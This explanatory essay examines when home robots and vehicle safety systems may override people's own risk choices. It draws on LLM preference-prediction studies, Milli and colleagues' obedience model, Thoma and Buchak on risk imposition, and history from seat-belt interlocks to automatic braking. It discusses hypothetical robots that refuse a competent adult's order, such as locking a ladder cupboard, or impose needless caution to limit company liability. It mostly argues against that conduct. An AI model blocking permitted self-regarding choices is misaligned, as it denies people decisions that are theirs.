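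In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 against the choices of 2,907 Americans. Each person read pairs of life stories that differed in income, length of life and much else, and chose the life they preferred. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a given person about 66% of the time, or 68% if it reasoned first, so it was a better guide to someone's choice than another person was. But it did this by predicting what most people prefer. Telling it a person's age, sex, marital status and number of children, along with their answers to eight questions about attitudes such as those to risk and longevity, made no meaningful difference. After allowing for random answers, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that about 20% of people really prefer the less popular life in a typical pair, so a robot that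 relied on GPT-5.4 would keep getting those people's preferences wrong.

More information about each person might help. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) collected answers to over 500 questions from each of more than 2,000 people so that researchers could build "digital twins", models meant to answer as a particular person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the basic twins predicted unseen answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the consistency people showed when they answered twice. Part of that success may come from predicting typical answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models predicting people's personality scores often stayed close to the population average, which keeps the average error low but misses unusual people. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* found that models matched their risk-taking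 to a described person reasonably well in simple situations but less well in complex ones.

Past choices should be more informative than a description. The 2026 update of *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (Kim, Kovach and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-5, Gemini and Claude as advisers to simulated customers. Each customer divided a budget between two assets, each with a 50% chance of being the only one to pay off. The models saw up to 125 of these choices and then recommended how the customer should divide 25 new budgets. For a typical customer, GPT-5's recommendations were within 5% of the ideal on average after five choices, but 120 more choices brought no further improvement. It learned ordinary risk aversion fairly well but mostly failed to learn disappointment aversion, which means giving extra weight to the worse outcome, much as Buchak's theory allows. Claude and three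 standard machine-learning methods learned both over a wide range of preferences, so the choices did contain the information GPT-5 missed. Real people make mistakes, unlike the simulated customers, so five of their choices would be less informative.

A machine can also learn from people's explanations of their choices. Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026), in *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, had 86 people choose between 20 pairs of lotteries and write down why, typically in about 27 words. A language model checked each explanation for 47 possible reasons, such as avoiding a loss. The reasons it found pointed to the person's actual choice 95% of the time. But a person's usual reasons predicted their next choice only 65.1% of the time, no better than everyone's reasons pooled together. The reasons people typically gave for a particular pair of lotteries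 did better, at 76.3%. A robot would therefore learn more from asking the woman why she wants to climb today than from building a profile of her as a cautious or bold person.

When a model knows little about someone, it may fall back on its own tendencies. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), 100 agents based on Llama 3.3 took less risk than 764 people did in a foraging game with a simulated predator, and their risk preferences varied less (a standard deviation of 0.19 against 0.33). GPT-5, by contrast, recommended the option with the highest average return when Kim and colleagues gave it no past choices. Cohen, Littor and colleagues point out in *Measuring risk preferences in large language models using adaptive binary search* (2026) that a model's own risk preference can shape the decisions it supports. Replacing the language model inside a robot could therefore change how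 it treats its owner, even though she hasn't changed.

### Should a robot obey an order that seems mistaken?

Suppose a robot has learned something about its owner's preferences, and she gives an order that doesn't fit them. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study this problem mathematically. In each round of their model, a person orders one of several actions, and the robot either obeys or does something else. Each action *a* has features *φ*(*a*), such as how much light it provides and how dangerous it is. Its value to the person is *θ* · *φ*(*a*), where *θ* contains the weight she gives to each feature. She knows *θ*, while the robot has to infer it from her orders. She usually orders the best action but sometimes makes a mistake:

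P(she orders *a*) ∝ exp(*θ* · *φ*(*a*) / *β*),

where a larger *β* means more mistakes. Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model of her is right, choosing the best action according to its average estimate of *θ* is never worse in expectation than obeying, and is better if she makes mistakes.

A history of orders can reveal a preference more reliably than any single order. Suppose a man's robot can walk beside him on the stairs or wait at the bottom. He always wants it beside him, but he presses the wrong button one time in five. A robot that obeys every order does what he wants 80% of the time. A robot that learns from his orders soon infers that "wait" is a slip, and does what he wants nearly every time.

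Now suppose he presses "wait" on purpose one day in five, because he is carrying laundry and needs the room. If the robot's model doesn't include laundry, it will treat those orders as slips too. It will be wrong one day in five, while the obedient robot is always right. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten features. Robots that lacked relevant features could do worse than obedient ones, while robots with extra, irrelevant features still did better. They recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. They also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain them. If the model often can't, the robot should go on obeying.

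The woman in the hall could easily have preferences that a robot's model leaves out. Suppose the model contains only light and danger, and assumes that nobody likes danger. Calling a neighbour provides the same light with less danger, so climbing could not be the better choice under any preferences the model allows. The robot would refuse to unlock the ladder cupboard however often she ordered it to, because its model does not include how much she values doing the job herself. Being obeyed may also matter to her for its own sake, but Milli and colleagues' theorem would cover that only if the robot's model contained that preference.

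The result in "Should Robots be Obedient?" (2017) is about how much value a robot can produce, and it doesn't settle whether the robot may overrule a competent adult. The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should lean towards obedience until their models of people are much better. Far more capable systems have appeared since then, but the studies of language models suggest that they still don't model individual attitudes to risk well enough.

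Later work covers cases where the machine knows about a danger that the person doesn't. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026) models a human leader and an assistant with different information. It identifies "safety traps", in which the assistant avoids harm indefinitely but never achieves what the person wanted. For example, if the ladder cupboard is permanently locked, nobody falls but the hall stays dark. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) sets out five steps for a machine to take before overriding a command, including a mediation process that weighs the person's autonomy against safety. It also cites an earlier procedure for a robot to explain its refusal, which lets the person tell the machine about a feature it is missing, such as the laundry.

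### Drift, privacy and feedback

Milli and colleagues assume that a person's preferences never change. When Abdel Haq and colleagues showed people the same pair of life stories again after four weeks, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. The researchers treat the changed answers as random error, but some people may have changed their minds, and two answers from each person aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

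A robot has to compromise between these explanations. Suppose the woman accepts a 200-in-a-million chance of falling on each monthly climb for ten years, then has a bad fall and accepts only 50 in a million afterward. A year later, a robot that averages all 132 observations would still estimate her limit at about 186. Using only the latest 12 would give the correct limit of 50, but the random error in the estimate would be about 3.3 times as large. The robot could learn her new limit sooner by asking her after the fall.

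Learning from behaviour also reduces a person's privacy. To tell Ann, Beth and Carol apart, a robot would have to know what each believes about ladders and who could come to help, which it might learn by listening to phone calls and keeping track of visitors. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that a system that observes too little misses the options a person turned down, while one that observes a lot may read meaning into accidents. A detailed record of a woman's climbs could also interest her son or an insurer. Processing the data inside the home would reduce the danger. Fuławka and colleagues used openly available models partly to avoid sending people's written explanations to a company overseas. Asking a person questions is less intrusive than watching her constantly, because she can decide what to tell the robot.

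A robot may get its worst data when it restricts the behaviour it is learning from. Suppose the woman would accept climbs with up to a 200-in-a-million chance of a fall, but the robot starts by blocking anything above 100, so it sees only climbs below that limit. Each month, it resets the limit to cover 90% of that month's climbs. If their risks are spread evenly below the old limit, the limit drops to 90, then 81, and after seven months to 48. From the robot's records, the woman would appear to be growing steadily more cautious, although her preferences had not changed.

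To avoid this, the robot should record both what she tries to do and what it lets her do, and should never count a blocked climb as a choice to stay on the ground. This record is still incomplete if she stops asking because she expects a refusal, or stands on a chair in a room without a camera. The robot would then need to ask her what she would do if the cupboard were unlocked, and she would need to believe that an honest answer won't keep it locked.

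## What to assume when a person's risk tolerance is unknown

On its first day in a home, a robot has no record of its owner's choices and at most a few answers to a questionnaire. When she fetches a ladder, it must still either intervene or do nothing. Whoever wrote its settings has already decided how much weight to give a possible fall, both for her and for thousands of other strangers.

Johanna Thoma examines the general problem in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022). A patient with a life-threatening condition can have a safe treatment, which is certain to shorten her life by two years, or a risky one, which has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it. The risky treatment shortens her life by 1.8 years on average, so a risk-neutral patient prefers it. A patient who squares the probability of the better outcome, as Buchak's theory allows, treats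 the risky option as equivalent to losing about 3.4 years, so she prefers the safe one. If both attitudes are rational, a doctor who knows every probability and how much the patient values each year may still not know which treatment to choose for her.

### Permissive, required and deferential

The doctor may use any reasonable attitude to risk under Thoma's permissive policy, but must use a single fixed attitude under the required one. Under deference, the doctor uses the patient's own attitude, or his best guess at it after taking reasonable steps to find out.

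One reason to defer to a person's risk attitude is that it helps determine what is good for her. A gamble with 18 years of life may not be in a cautious patient's interest, even if the expected loss is smaller. Another is that the decision would ordinarily have been hers, so ignoring her attitude looks paternalistic. But Thoma doubts that these reasons are enough if a risk attitude is only a strategy for getting what one wants. If someone always takes the left of two identical lettuces, a person shopping for her doesn't need to do the same. A cautious person may even want a bolder one to act for her, as when a woman recovering from a hip operation chooses a physiotherapist because he pushes her harder than she would push herself. A defender of deference can reply that he is still doing as she asked, but then he is following her instructions and not her attitude to risk.

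Luc Bovens argues that people choosing for others may pick which attitude to risk to apply, because they are responsible for the choice. A doctor who has to live with the result may reasonably refuse to let a disaster "happen on my watch", even if the patient would have taken the chance. Thoma replies that if the doctor may pick the attitude, it is unclear why he may only be more cautious than the patient. A surgeon who enjoys taking risks could then choose the risky treatment for a frightened patient.

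The argument works better for declining to help than for interfering. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a financial adviser can't prevent a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency, but doesn't have to help him do it. A robot's maker might likewise decide that the robot won't carry a ladder up from the cellar, but that decision doesn't give the maker the right to lock the ladder away.

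The required view is most attractive when nobody knows the patient's attitude to risk. The doctor then can't defer to it, and his own attitude seems irrelevant, so he needs some other standard. The view is much less attractive when he does know the patient's attitude, because he might have to give her a treatment she would have refused. Even when the person's attitude is unknown, a single standard can be too rigid. Thoma reports an argument by Hecht that one may gamble on a vulnerable person's behalf if doing so could give them a minimally decent life. A man who hasn't left his flat for a year might reasonably want a robot to help him to the lift, although he could fall on the way.

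### Buchak's cautious default

Buchak would defer to a person's risk attitude when it is known, and otherwise assume the most risk-averse attitude within reason. In her example, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly ease a pulled muscle. He could reasonably choose either for himself, but Buchak thinks that anyone choosing for him without knowing his risk attitude should use ice. If a pulled muscle were very unlikely, heat would be right, because choosing ice would then take an unreasonable degree of risk aversion.

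Buchak's argument depends on how the chooser could justify the decision afterwards. If ice fails to help, the chooser can explain that heat might have caused intense pain. But if heat does cause intense pain, "it might have brought you relief" is a poor excuse. She concludes that bad results need a stronger justification than mildly disappointing ones. The chooser has that justification if they know the person would have taken the gamble, but not if they know only that most people would, because this person may be in the minority. In matters of taste, though, the chooser can sensibly go by what most people like, as when buying ice cream for a stranger.

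Clatterbuck and colleagues quote another of her examples. A driver whose rear seat belts are broken needs her passengers' permission before she drives them, but doesn't need it to arrive late because she was fixing the belts. They object that this reasoning counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. A client whose financial planner is too cautious loses a chance of a much better retirement, and has good grounds to complain. Treating that lost chance as less serious than a loss of the same size is already risk-averse, so the argument partly assumes its conclusion. The seat-belt example also depends on the delay being short, since the passengers could reasonably complain if the driver cancelled the carpool for a year.

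Buchak uses the same principle to argue that society should give extra weight to the interests of its worse-off members. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* objects that her method can recommend choices that every rational person affected would reject. A cautious default could have that result on a smaller scale. If a company adopts the most cautious reasonable setting and none of its customers is that cautious, they might all prefer a different one.

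### A walk to the park

Suppose a robot doesn't know how much risk an 82-year-old man accepts on his morning walk. Each walk carries a 20-in-a-million chance of a broken hip, which would be as bad for him as missing 30,000 walks. The expected harm is equivalent to missing 0.6 of a walk, so a risk-neutral man would go out. A man who weighted the fall at twice its probability would count the harm as 1.2 walks and stay in. A robot that assumed the second attitude by default would keep him at home every day, because each day's walk is equally dangerous.

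This calculation leaves out the danger of staying home. Suppose a year without walks would weaken his legs enough to add 2% to his chance of breaking a hip indoors. That averages about 55 in a million for each day he stays in, compared with 20 in a million for each walk. The more he dreads a broken hip, the stronger his reason to go out. So great caution doesn't necessarily favour the restriction, and a robot that counts only the falls it can prevent today will apply Buchak's principle wrongly.

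If his legs would be fine either way, Buchak's principle does favour staying in, and he loses a pleasure he might have thought well worth the danger. But the principle is for decisions that one person makes *for* another, and the man in his coat has already made this one himself. The cautious default is better suited to what the robot does to him, such as how fast it pushes his wheelchair or whether it tries to lift him after a fall. He hasn't chosen those risks, and a slower wheelchair is only a minor inconvenience to him.

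### Representative or tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models for an AI agent. A proxy agent represents its user, as an attorney or personal assistant does, and should take risks as the user would. An off-the-shelf tool only has to produce good results. Its developer sets its attitude to risk, and customers choose between versions with published track records.

They model the tool on the menu of funds in an American retirement plan. They reproduce hypothetical figures from the broker Charles Schwab for $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014. A conservative portfolio would have grown to about $390,000, with a maximum loss of 14%, and an aggressive one to about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44%. An investor can compare these figures and pick a portfolio without anyone measuring her risk tolerance.

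A protective system resembles the tool in most of its work. The woman in the hall doesn't need a robot whose fall detection is tailored to her. Its maker could offer three settings and publish how many falls each one detected, how many false alarms it raised and how often it stopped people from doing what they wanted. That would be better than setting the system by the user's demographic group, another option on Clatterbuck and colleagues' list, because demographic group is a poor guide to one person's attitude to risk.

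The comparison with a tool fails when the robot overrides her. A locked cupboard may be her son's tool, or the manufacturer's, but she isn't using it for any purpose of her own. A good representative wouldn't act against her instructions either. When the robot makes a decision she would otherwise have made herself, such as whether to climb or whom to tell about it, a representative's standard is better than a tool's. Thoma similarly suggests that the duty to defer may be stronger when the other person would ordinarily have made the choice.

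### One user and ten million uses

The same risk can look negligible to a user and alarming to a designer. Suppose a robot allows an activity that carries a 5-in-a-million chance of death. Somebody who does it once has a 99.9995% chance of surviving. If people do it 10 million times, the designer should expect about 50 deaths and, if the risks are independent, can be almost certain of at least 30.

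Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls the underlying question the moral proxy problem. Machines that can't be morally responsible make decisions on behalf of human beings, but it is often unclear whom they are acting for. A machine may act for its user, who faces one choice at a time, or for the designers and regulators who control many machines at once.

In one of Thoma's cases, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that it will kill that person. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Changing lanes causes fewer deaths on average (0.002 against 0.003). Thoma thinks many people would still stay in lane to rule out killing two, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. But a designer has to choose for every car. Over 100,000 such cases,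 staying in lane would kill about 300 people, while changing lanes would kill about 200 and have only a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250, so staying in lane looks unreasonable from the designer's position.

The designer and the user can therefore reasonably want different attitudes to risk, because chance averages out for the designer but not for the user. But Thoma's argument implies that the designer should be risk-neutral, which often means being *less* cautious than the user. The 50 deaths seem to call for more caution only because that figure leaves out the benefits of the 10 million uses. Suppose each use is worth $100 to the user and carries a risk of 5 micromorts, which she values at the average of $14.20 each. The risk costs her $71, so she gains $29. Multiplying by 10 million uses keeps the gain positive, at $290 million after subtracting $710 million for the 50 deaths.

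The large number does make small improvements more valuable. A better sensor that cut the risk by a tenth would save about five lives, worth $71 million at the same rate, though no user would notice the difference. The designer's view is a strong reason to build the sensor.

Better overall results are a much weaker reason to overrule a user who is climbing her own ladder than they are in the lane-changing case. The car has to either change lanes or not, and the people who may die are not its owner. The person on the ladder bears the risk herself and gets the light. A better total across 10 million homes doesn't help a woman who wanted to climb and couldn't, or a more timid one whose robot urged her up. Thoma similarly argues that every driver gains when cars coordinate to prevent traffic jams, but a cautious user gains nothing from a risk-neutral design just because it gives better results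 overall.

Thoma doesn't choose between the two positions because both have drawbacks. Machines that follow their users' caution will almost certainly produce worse outcomes overall, while those that follow their designers' calculations will sometimes do what even thoughtful users would reject, and will move decisions from individuals to companies and governments. She sees promise in the idea that companies should not impose one answer where reasonable people disagree, which favours settings that users can change. Such settings seem the better solution when a risk falls only on the user, who can still choose to take a long view. Thoma notes that someone who faces the same risk very often may have reason to be risk-neutral about each instance, which is good advice for a person deciding whether to take a daily walk.

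### How people choose for others

Designers who pick a default by intuition will probably not match what their users want. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others*, combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between the risks people took for themselves and for others, though the results varied with the kind of decision and how the researchers framed it. The title of *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* suggests that physical danger may be an exception. Thoma cites another meta-analysis, by Polman and Wu, in which people's choices for others had little relation to their predictions of what the others would choose.

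*What Motivates Paternalism* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020) studied people's motives for restricting others' choices. Participants acting as "Choice Architects" decided which of three payment plans another person could choose. Taking more money now meant getting less in total. In one set, the most patient plan paid nothing now and €15 in six months. Thirty-one percent of the architects withheld a plan that paid €4 now and €2 later, although they could have allowed it and sent a message advising against it. The architects generally believed that their restrictions helped.

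In an experiment on patience with money, some participants, called architects, could limit other people's choices. Architects who were more patient themselves set stricter limits, which forced others to be more patient. They also wrongly expected other people to choose much as they did, so they expected to frustrate people about as often as impatient architects did. A cautious engineer could make the same mistake by assuming that hardly anyone will mind a locked cupboard. However, the experiment did not involve any risk of injury.

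Grossmann (2024), in *Knowledge and Freedom*, tested risk directly by having choice architects either let another person choose between a safe €15 and a lottery worth €16 on average, or impose one of the two. When the other person knew the odds, architects intervened over 60% less often, much as a soft paternalist would recommend. Those who imposed an option gave their own preference about a third of the weight, even when they knew what the other person would have chosen with full information.

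The architects also favoured safety for its own sake. They imposed the safe sum in 79.6% of cases when both people preferred it, but imposed the lottery in only 52.2% of cases when both preferred that. Grossmann suggests that a safe option may appeal because nobody can regret it later. This resembles Buchak's idea about justification, but here it led people to impose caution that neither party wanted. Architects who intervened were also 29.7 percentage points less likely to give the other person information, so a company that is keen to restrict its customers may be a poor judge of whether it has told them enough.

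Giving people a gentler way to restrict others may not make them give up the harsher one. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) describes an experiment in which people made rules for others playing a game with a hidden bomb. They used waiting periods alongside bans rather than in place of them.

### Defaults set by companies that can be sued

Developers also have reason to be cautious because they may be held liable for what their systems do. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish legal, reputational and moral liability. They describe a Canadian ruling that made Air Canada honor a refund its chatbot had promised against company policy. They also cite the observation that courts compensate people more readily for actual losses than for missed opportunities. A man's family may sue if he breaks his hip on a walk that his robot could have prevented, but they would have no accident to sue over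 if the robot kept him indoors for five years.

An invented example shows how far this can separate a company's interests from its customers'. Suppose that, in the earlier case of 10 million uses and 50 expected deaths, a lock would prevent 25 of the deaths, which is worth $355 million at $14.2 million each. Being locked out costs users $50 each time, or $500 million in total, so the lock leaves them $145 million worse off. But if each death would have cost the company $2 million in claims, the lock saves it $50 million. The company therefore profits from the lock unless enough customers refuse to buy the robot.

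Fear of blame doesn't always make people choose the safest option. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* proposes that people who fear blame when choosing for others will favour sure gains but avoid sure losses, sometimes by gambling. A company that fears blame might prefer whatever is easiest to defend, such as calling an ambulance for every stumble, even if the calls upset people and rarely help.

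Clatterbuck and colleagues think developers' own attitudes to risk deserve some weight, since developers share responsibility for the results. That is reasonable when a company decides what its robot will help with, but it is a poor reason for stopping a competent adult from doing something herself, because the company would be protecting its own money by limiting her freedom. If the company blocks her because it fears lawsuits, it should at least say so rather than claim to be protecting her.

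A developer can reduce the conflict by stating in advance what it will take responsibility for. Clatterbuck and colleagues praise Google for promising to cover the legal risk if a user of its Duet AI tool faced a copyright claim. A robot's maker could similarly accept responsibility for a missed fall or a faulty sensor, and make clear that the decision to use a ladder belongs to the owner. But it could not shift responsibility to her just by making her press "accept" as she reaches for the cupboard. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that last-second approval is not a real endorsement unless the user has enough information and attention to understand what she is approving. The company would do better to ask her when she first sets up the robot.

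## Cars and aircraft that overrule the people operating them

American cars that would not start for some drivers appeared in 1973, long before home robots that could lock a ladder cupboard. Engineers have since built speed limiters, automatic brakes and aircraft that can override their pilots. Some of these systems have saved lives, owners have disconnected others, and one contributed to the deaths of 346 people.

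### The seat-belt interlock

American cars of the late 1960s had seat belts, but few people wore them. In a survey reported by the National Academies Press, 9% to 16% of drivers of 1968 to 1971 models wore only a lap belt, and 1% to 6% wore both lap and shoulder belts. Advertising campaigns made little difference, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for cars, turned to technology.

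NHTSA's first attempt to get people to wear seat belts was a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted with the car in gear. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), drivers silenced it by tucking the fastened belt behind the seat or tying a knot in it. So NHTSA required an interlock on every 1974 model, starting in August 1973. The engine would start only if the driver sat down and then pulled out or latched the belt, which defeated both tricks. The interlock also checked the front passenger seat, so a heavy bag of shopping there could stop the car from starting. A driver who unbuckled after starting the engine heard only a warning.

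Researchers watched drivers at 138 sites in and around six American cities and found a large effect.

| Model year and equipment | Drivers wearing a belt |
|---|---|
| 1972, no reminder | 23% |
| 1972, light and buzzer | 25% |
| 1973, light and buzzer | 28% |
| 1974, interlock | 59% |

Drivers of newer cars tended to wear belts more anyway, but that doesn't explain a gap of 31 percentage points between one model year and the next. An NHTSA study in 19 cities put belt use in interlock cars even higher, at about 67%. The increase didn't last, because many owners disconnected the device or found a way round it. NHTSA had some warning of this, since a third of the drivers in a study of rental cars before the rule took effect had said they would disconnect such a system in their own car.

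These studies measured belt use, not injuries. If wearing a belt cut a driver's risk of death by 45%, NHTSA's estimate for modern lap and shoulder belts, raising belt use from 28% to 59% would reduce drivers' deaths by about 16%. This figure is rough, and the benefit shrank as people disconnected their interlocks.

The public hated the interlock. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw recalls that Congress received more letters about it than about President Nixon's "Saturday Night Massacre", the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. In 1974, Congress barred NHTSA from requiring either the interlock or a continuous buzzer. NHTSA instead required a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. When researchers tried the eight-second version in rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers buckled up, compared with 12.8% in cars with no reminder. The trade magazine Automotive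 Fleet reported an NHTSA survey in which overall belt use had fallen from 25% to about 20% in three years.

The interlock is the clearest case of a machine overruling adults about a risk mainly to themselves, and that risk was much larger than the risk of one trip up a stepladder. If a belt removes 45% of Howard's 270 micromorts a year from motor vehicles, it saves about 120 micromorts a year. For someone who drives two or three times a day, that is about 0.13 per trip, worth nearly $2 at the average price of $14.20 per micromort. A driver who knew this and still refused to wear the belt would have to find it very unpleasant or care much less about safety than most people.

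In a 1978 survey, people who seldom wore seat belts called them confining and uncomfortable, but many also believed that belts were dangerous. They were wrong about the risk. Even a soft paternalist may correct that kind of mistake, and publicity had failed to correct it. The interlock was therefore easier to justify than a lock on the woman's ladder cupboard would be. But it failed Conly's requirement that a coercive measure must work, because it lasted only about a year and made regulators and carmakers wary of anything similar for decades.

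Americans later accepted a different kind of compulsion, the seat-belt laws that states began passing in the 1980s. By 2002, belt use had reached 80% where police could stop a driver just for being unbelted, and 69% elsewhere. A fine is also paternalistic, but elected legislators voted for it, and it doesn't leave drivers stranded when a sensor fails.

The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes a later, gentler interlock from General Motors, sold to fleets on some 2015 models, that keeps the car out of gear for 30 seconds if the people in front are unbelted. A driver determined to go without a belt can wait out the delay. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tested cars with this system and found that such interlocks can increase belt use.

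### Intelligent speed assistance

Speeding endangers other people as well as the driver, yet European law makes it easier for drivers to override a car's speed safeguards than American law made it to override seat belt safeguards in 1974.

Intelligent speed assistance uses a camera that reads road signs, a digital map, or both to find the speed limit, and responds when the car exceeds it. The European Union has required it in new models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. Manufacturers can choose a sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, or an automatic reduction in power. In every version, the driver must still be able to exceed the limit, for instance by pressing harder on the pedal. The driver can also turn the system off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

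Between 2004 and 2006, University of Leeds researchers ran trials in Britain in which 79 people drove cars that would not accelerate past the speed limit unless the driver overrode the system. Driving far above the limit became much rarer, and speeds varied less. But drivers tended to override the system on the roads where it was most needed. Those with the most to gain from it also overrode it most, so a voluntary limit works best on people who need it less.

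Letting drivers override a safety system may lead to many more deaths. In 2005, Leeds researchers estimated that a simple system that made speeding impossible would prevent 20% of injury accidents and 37% of fatal ones if every vehicle in Britain had it. They expected a version that drivers could turn on and off to prevent about half as many. They based these predictions on the known relationship between speed and crashes, not on accident counts from cars with the system.

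Mill's principle would allow the EU to be stricter, since the people saved would include pedestrians and other drivers. The practical reasons for letting drivers override the system are stronger than the moral ones. A camera may read a 30 sign meant for a side road, and a driver may need to accelerate to get out of another vehicle's way. An unpopular system might also have been abandoned, as the interlock was. Even the mild version annoys some drivers, and Renault and Dacia now fit a button that drivers can press twice to turn off the warnings they have selected in advance.

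### Cars that would refuse a drunk driver

The United States has ordered a stronger measure against drunk driving but still has no rule putting it into effect. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 requires NHTSA to mandate technology in new passenger cars that can "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation" when the driver is impaired. The technology may monitor how someone drives, detect whether their blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, or do both. It must work passively, which NHTSA takes to mean without any direct action by the people in the car.

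According to NHTSA's February 2026 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, 12,429 people died in 2023 in crashes involving a driver with at least 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood. NHTSA attributes 94% of such crashes to the alcohol and values each death at about $14.1 million, which comes to $165 billion for the year. Many of the dead were the drunk drivers themselves, but the danger to passengers, pedestrians and other motorists is enough to justify stopping them. Being drunk also reduces a person's ability to weigh the decision to drive, so a soft paternalist would have few objections.

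The law set a deadline of November 2024 for the final rule and allowed an extension of up to three years. NHTSA asked the public for information in January 2024 and received more than 3,000 comments. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment by Thomas Massie to cut off money for the rule, according to Hoodline (2026). *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column critical of the mandate, reported on 24 October that NHTSA had still not formally proposed a rule.

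The main obstacle is detecting impairment. NHTSA found no car in production that can passively measure whether a driver has reached the legal alcohol limit. A research programme it began with carmakers in 2008 is developing breath and touch sensors. Some states are testing a breath sensor in official vehicles, but the driver has to breathe towards it. Camera systems are more common, although most are designed to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness. The *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) from Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) states that the technology "already exists today", which is true of prototypes and of the breath-test interlocks that courts order for convicted drunk drivers, though those interlocks aren't passive.

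NHTSA warns that a system that detects drunk drivers with 99.9% accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of mistakes a year, counting both sober drivers stopped and drunk drivers missed. That estimate seems too low, since 0.1% of the 227 billion annual trips in NHTSA's own figures is 227 million. The agency knows of no technology that comes close to 99.9% accuracy.

It also has to decide what the car should do. Refusing to move is fairly safe if the car is parked at home, but it could endanger a sober woman who is wrongly flagged while trying to get away from a violent partner. If the system detects alcohol on a motorway, stopping in the lane could cause the crash it was meant to prevent. NHTSA is studying other responses, including a warning light.

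Opponents call this a "kill switch", and the law does require cars that can refuse to drive or limit how they drive. Its definition of the technology doesn't mention a way for the driver to overrule a mistake, so worries about false alarms and emergencies are reasonable. So are worries about privacy, which NHTSA lists among the problems it must solve. But the definition describes only equipment that detects impairment and responds to it, whereas "kill switch" also suggests that an official could turn off somebody's car remotely. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, rejects the claim that the government will start doing this in 2027. No rule exists yet, so carmakers have no standard to meet.

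A drunk driver's risk tolerance is irrelevant because drunk driving endangers others. A sober driver whom the system misjudges doesn't pose that danger, so their risk tolerance still matters, and a good rule would need to give them a quick way to challenge the result. A second test, such as blowing into a tube, would let a sober driver leave within a minute while still stopping a drunk one.

### False braking and the off switch

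Automatic emergency braking already overrules drivers every day. A radar or camera detects an obstacle, and the car brakes if the driver doesn't react in time. IIHS research found that cars with forward-collision warning and automatic braking had about half as many rear-end crashes as the same models without them. The technology also protects people in other cars, and it acts when the driver probably hasn't noticed the danger, much like the man on Mill's bridge.

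Automatic braking can also activate when nothing is in the way. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints in nine months of sudden braking at highway speed, often while the car was controlling its own speed. That is less than one complaint per 1,000 cars, but the share of cars affected was probably higher because most people never write to a regulator. NHTSA knew of no resulting crashes or injuries at the time. A separate investigation, which by 2024 covered nearly 3 million Hondas, included reports of both. When a car brakes hard without warning, the driver behind may not have time to stop, so a false alarm also creates a risk for people who never chose the system.

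NHTSA's 2024 standard for automatic braking includes two tests for unnecessary braking. The car has to drive over a steel plate in the road, and between two parked cars, without braking hard. A car that passes could still brake for a shadow or a bridge, but the tests at least stop a manufacturer from improving its crash results by making the brakes oversensitive.

In the summer of 2026, headlines reported that one in five drivers switches off safety technology. Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* attributes the figure to a survey of 1,350 British motorists, conducted by the polling company Censuswide for Dick Lovett, a group of car dealerships. Of those surveyed, 21.3% said they disable automatic emergency braking, and many of them complained that driver aids are too aggressive and cause more trouble than they prevent. Nearly 18% avoided lane-keeping assistance,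 which steers a drifting car back into its lane. Among those with adaptive cruise control, 25.9% never used it, but that system is mainly a convenience, so leaving it off is different from disabling emergency braking.

With 1,350 respondents, the 21.3% has a margin of error of about two points, but a bigger worry is that some respondents misunderstood the question. Cars built to current international rules turn emergency braking back on at every start, so a driver who wanted it off would have to disable it on every trip. Some respondents may have meant that they had done so once, or may have been thinking of a different beep. A decade ago, IIHS researchers checked nearly 1,000 cars brought to American dealerships for servicing and found front crash prevention switched on in 93% of them and lane systems in only 51%. Those cars were older and in another country, but the researchers inspected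 the settings directly instead of relying on drivers' answers.

Both sources suggest that many people turn these systems off, but they differ on which ones. In the American cars, drivers mostly kept automatic braking, which seldom acts, and turned off the lane system, which reacts every time they drift. A driver may turn off a system because it beeps all day, without being willing to accept more danger, so the setting alone isn't reliable evidence of high risk tolerance.

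### An aircraft that waits for the pilot

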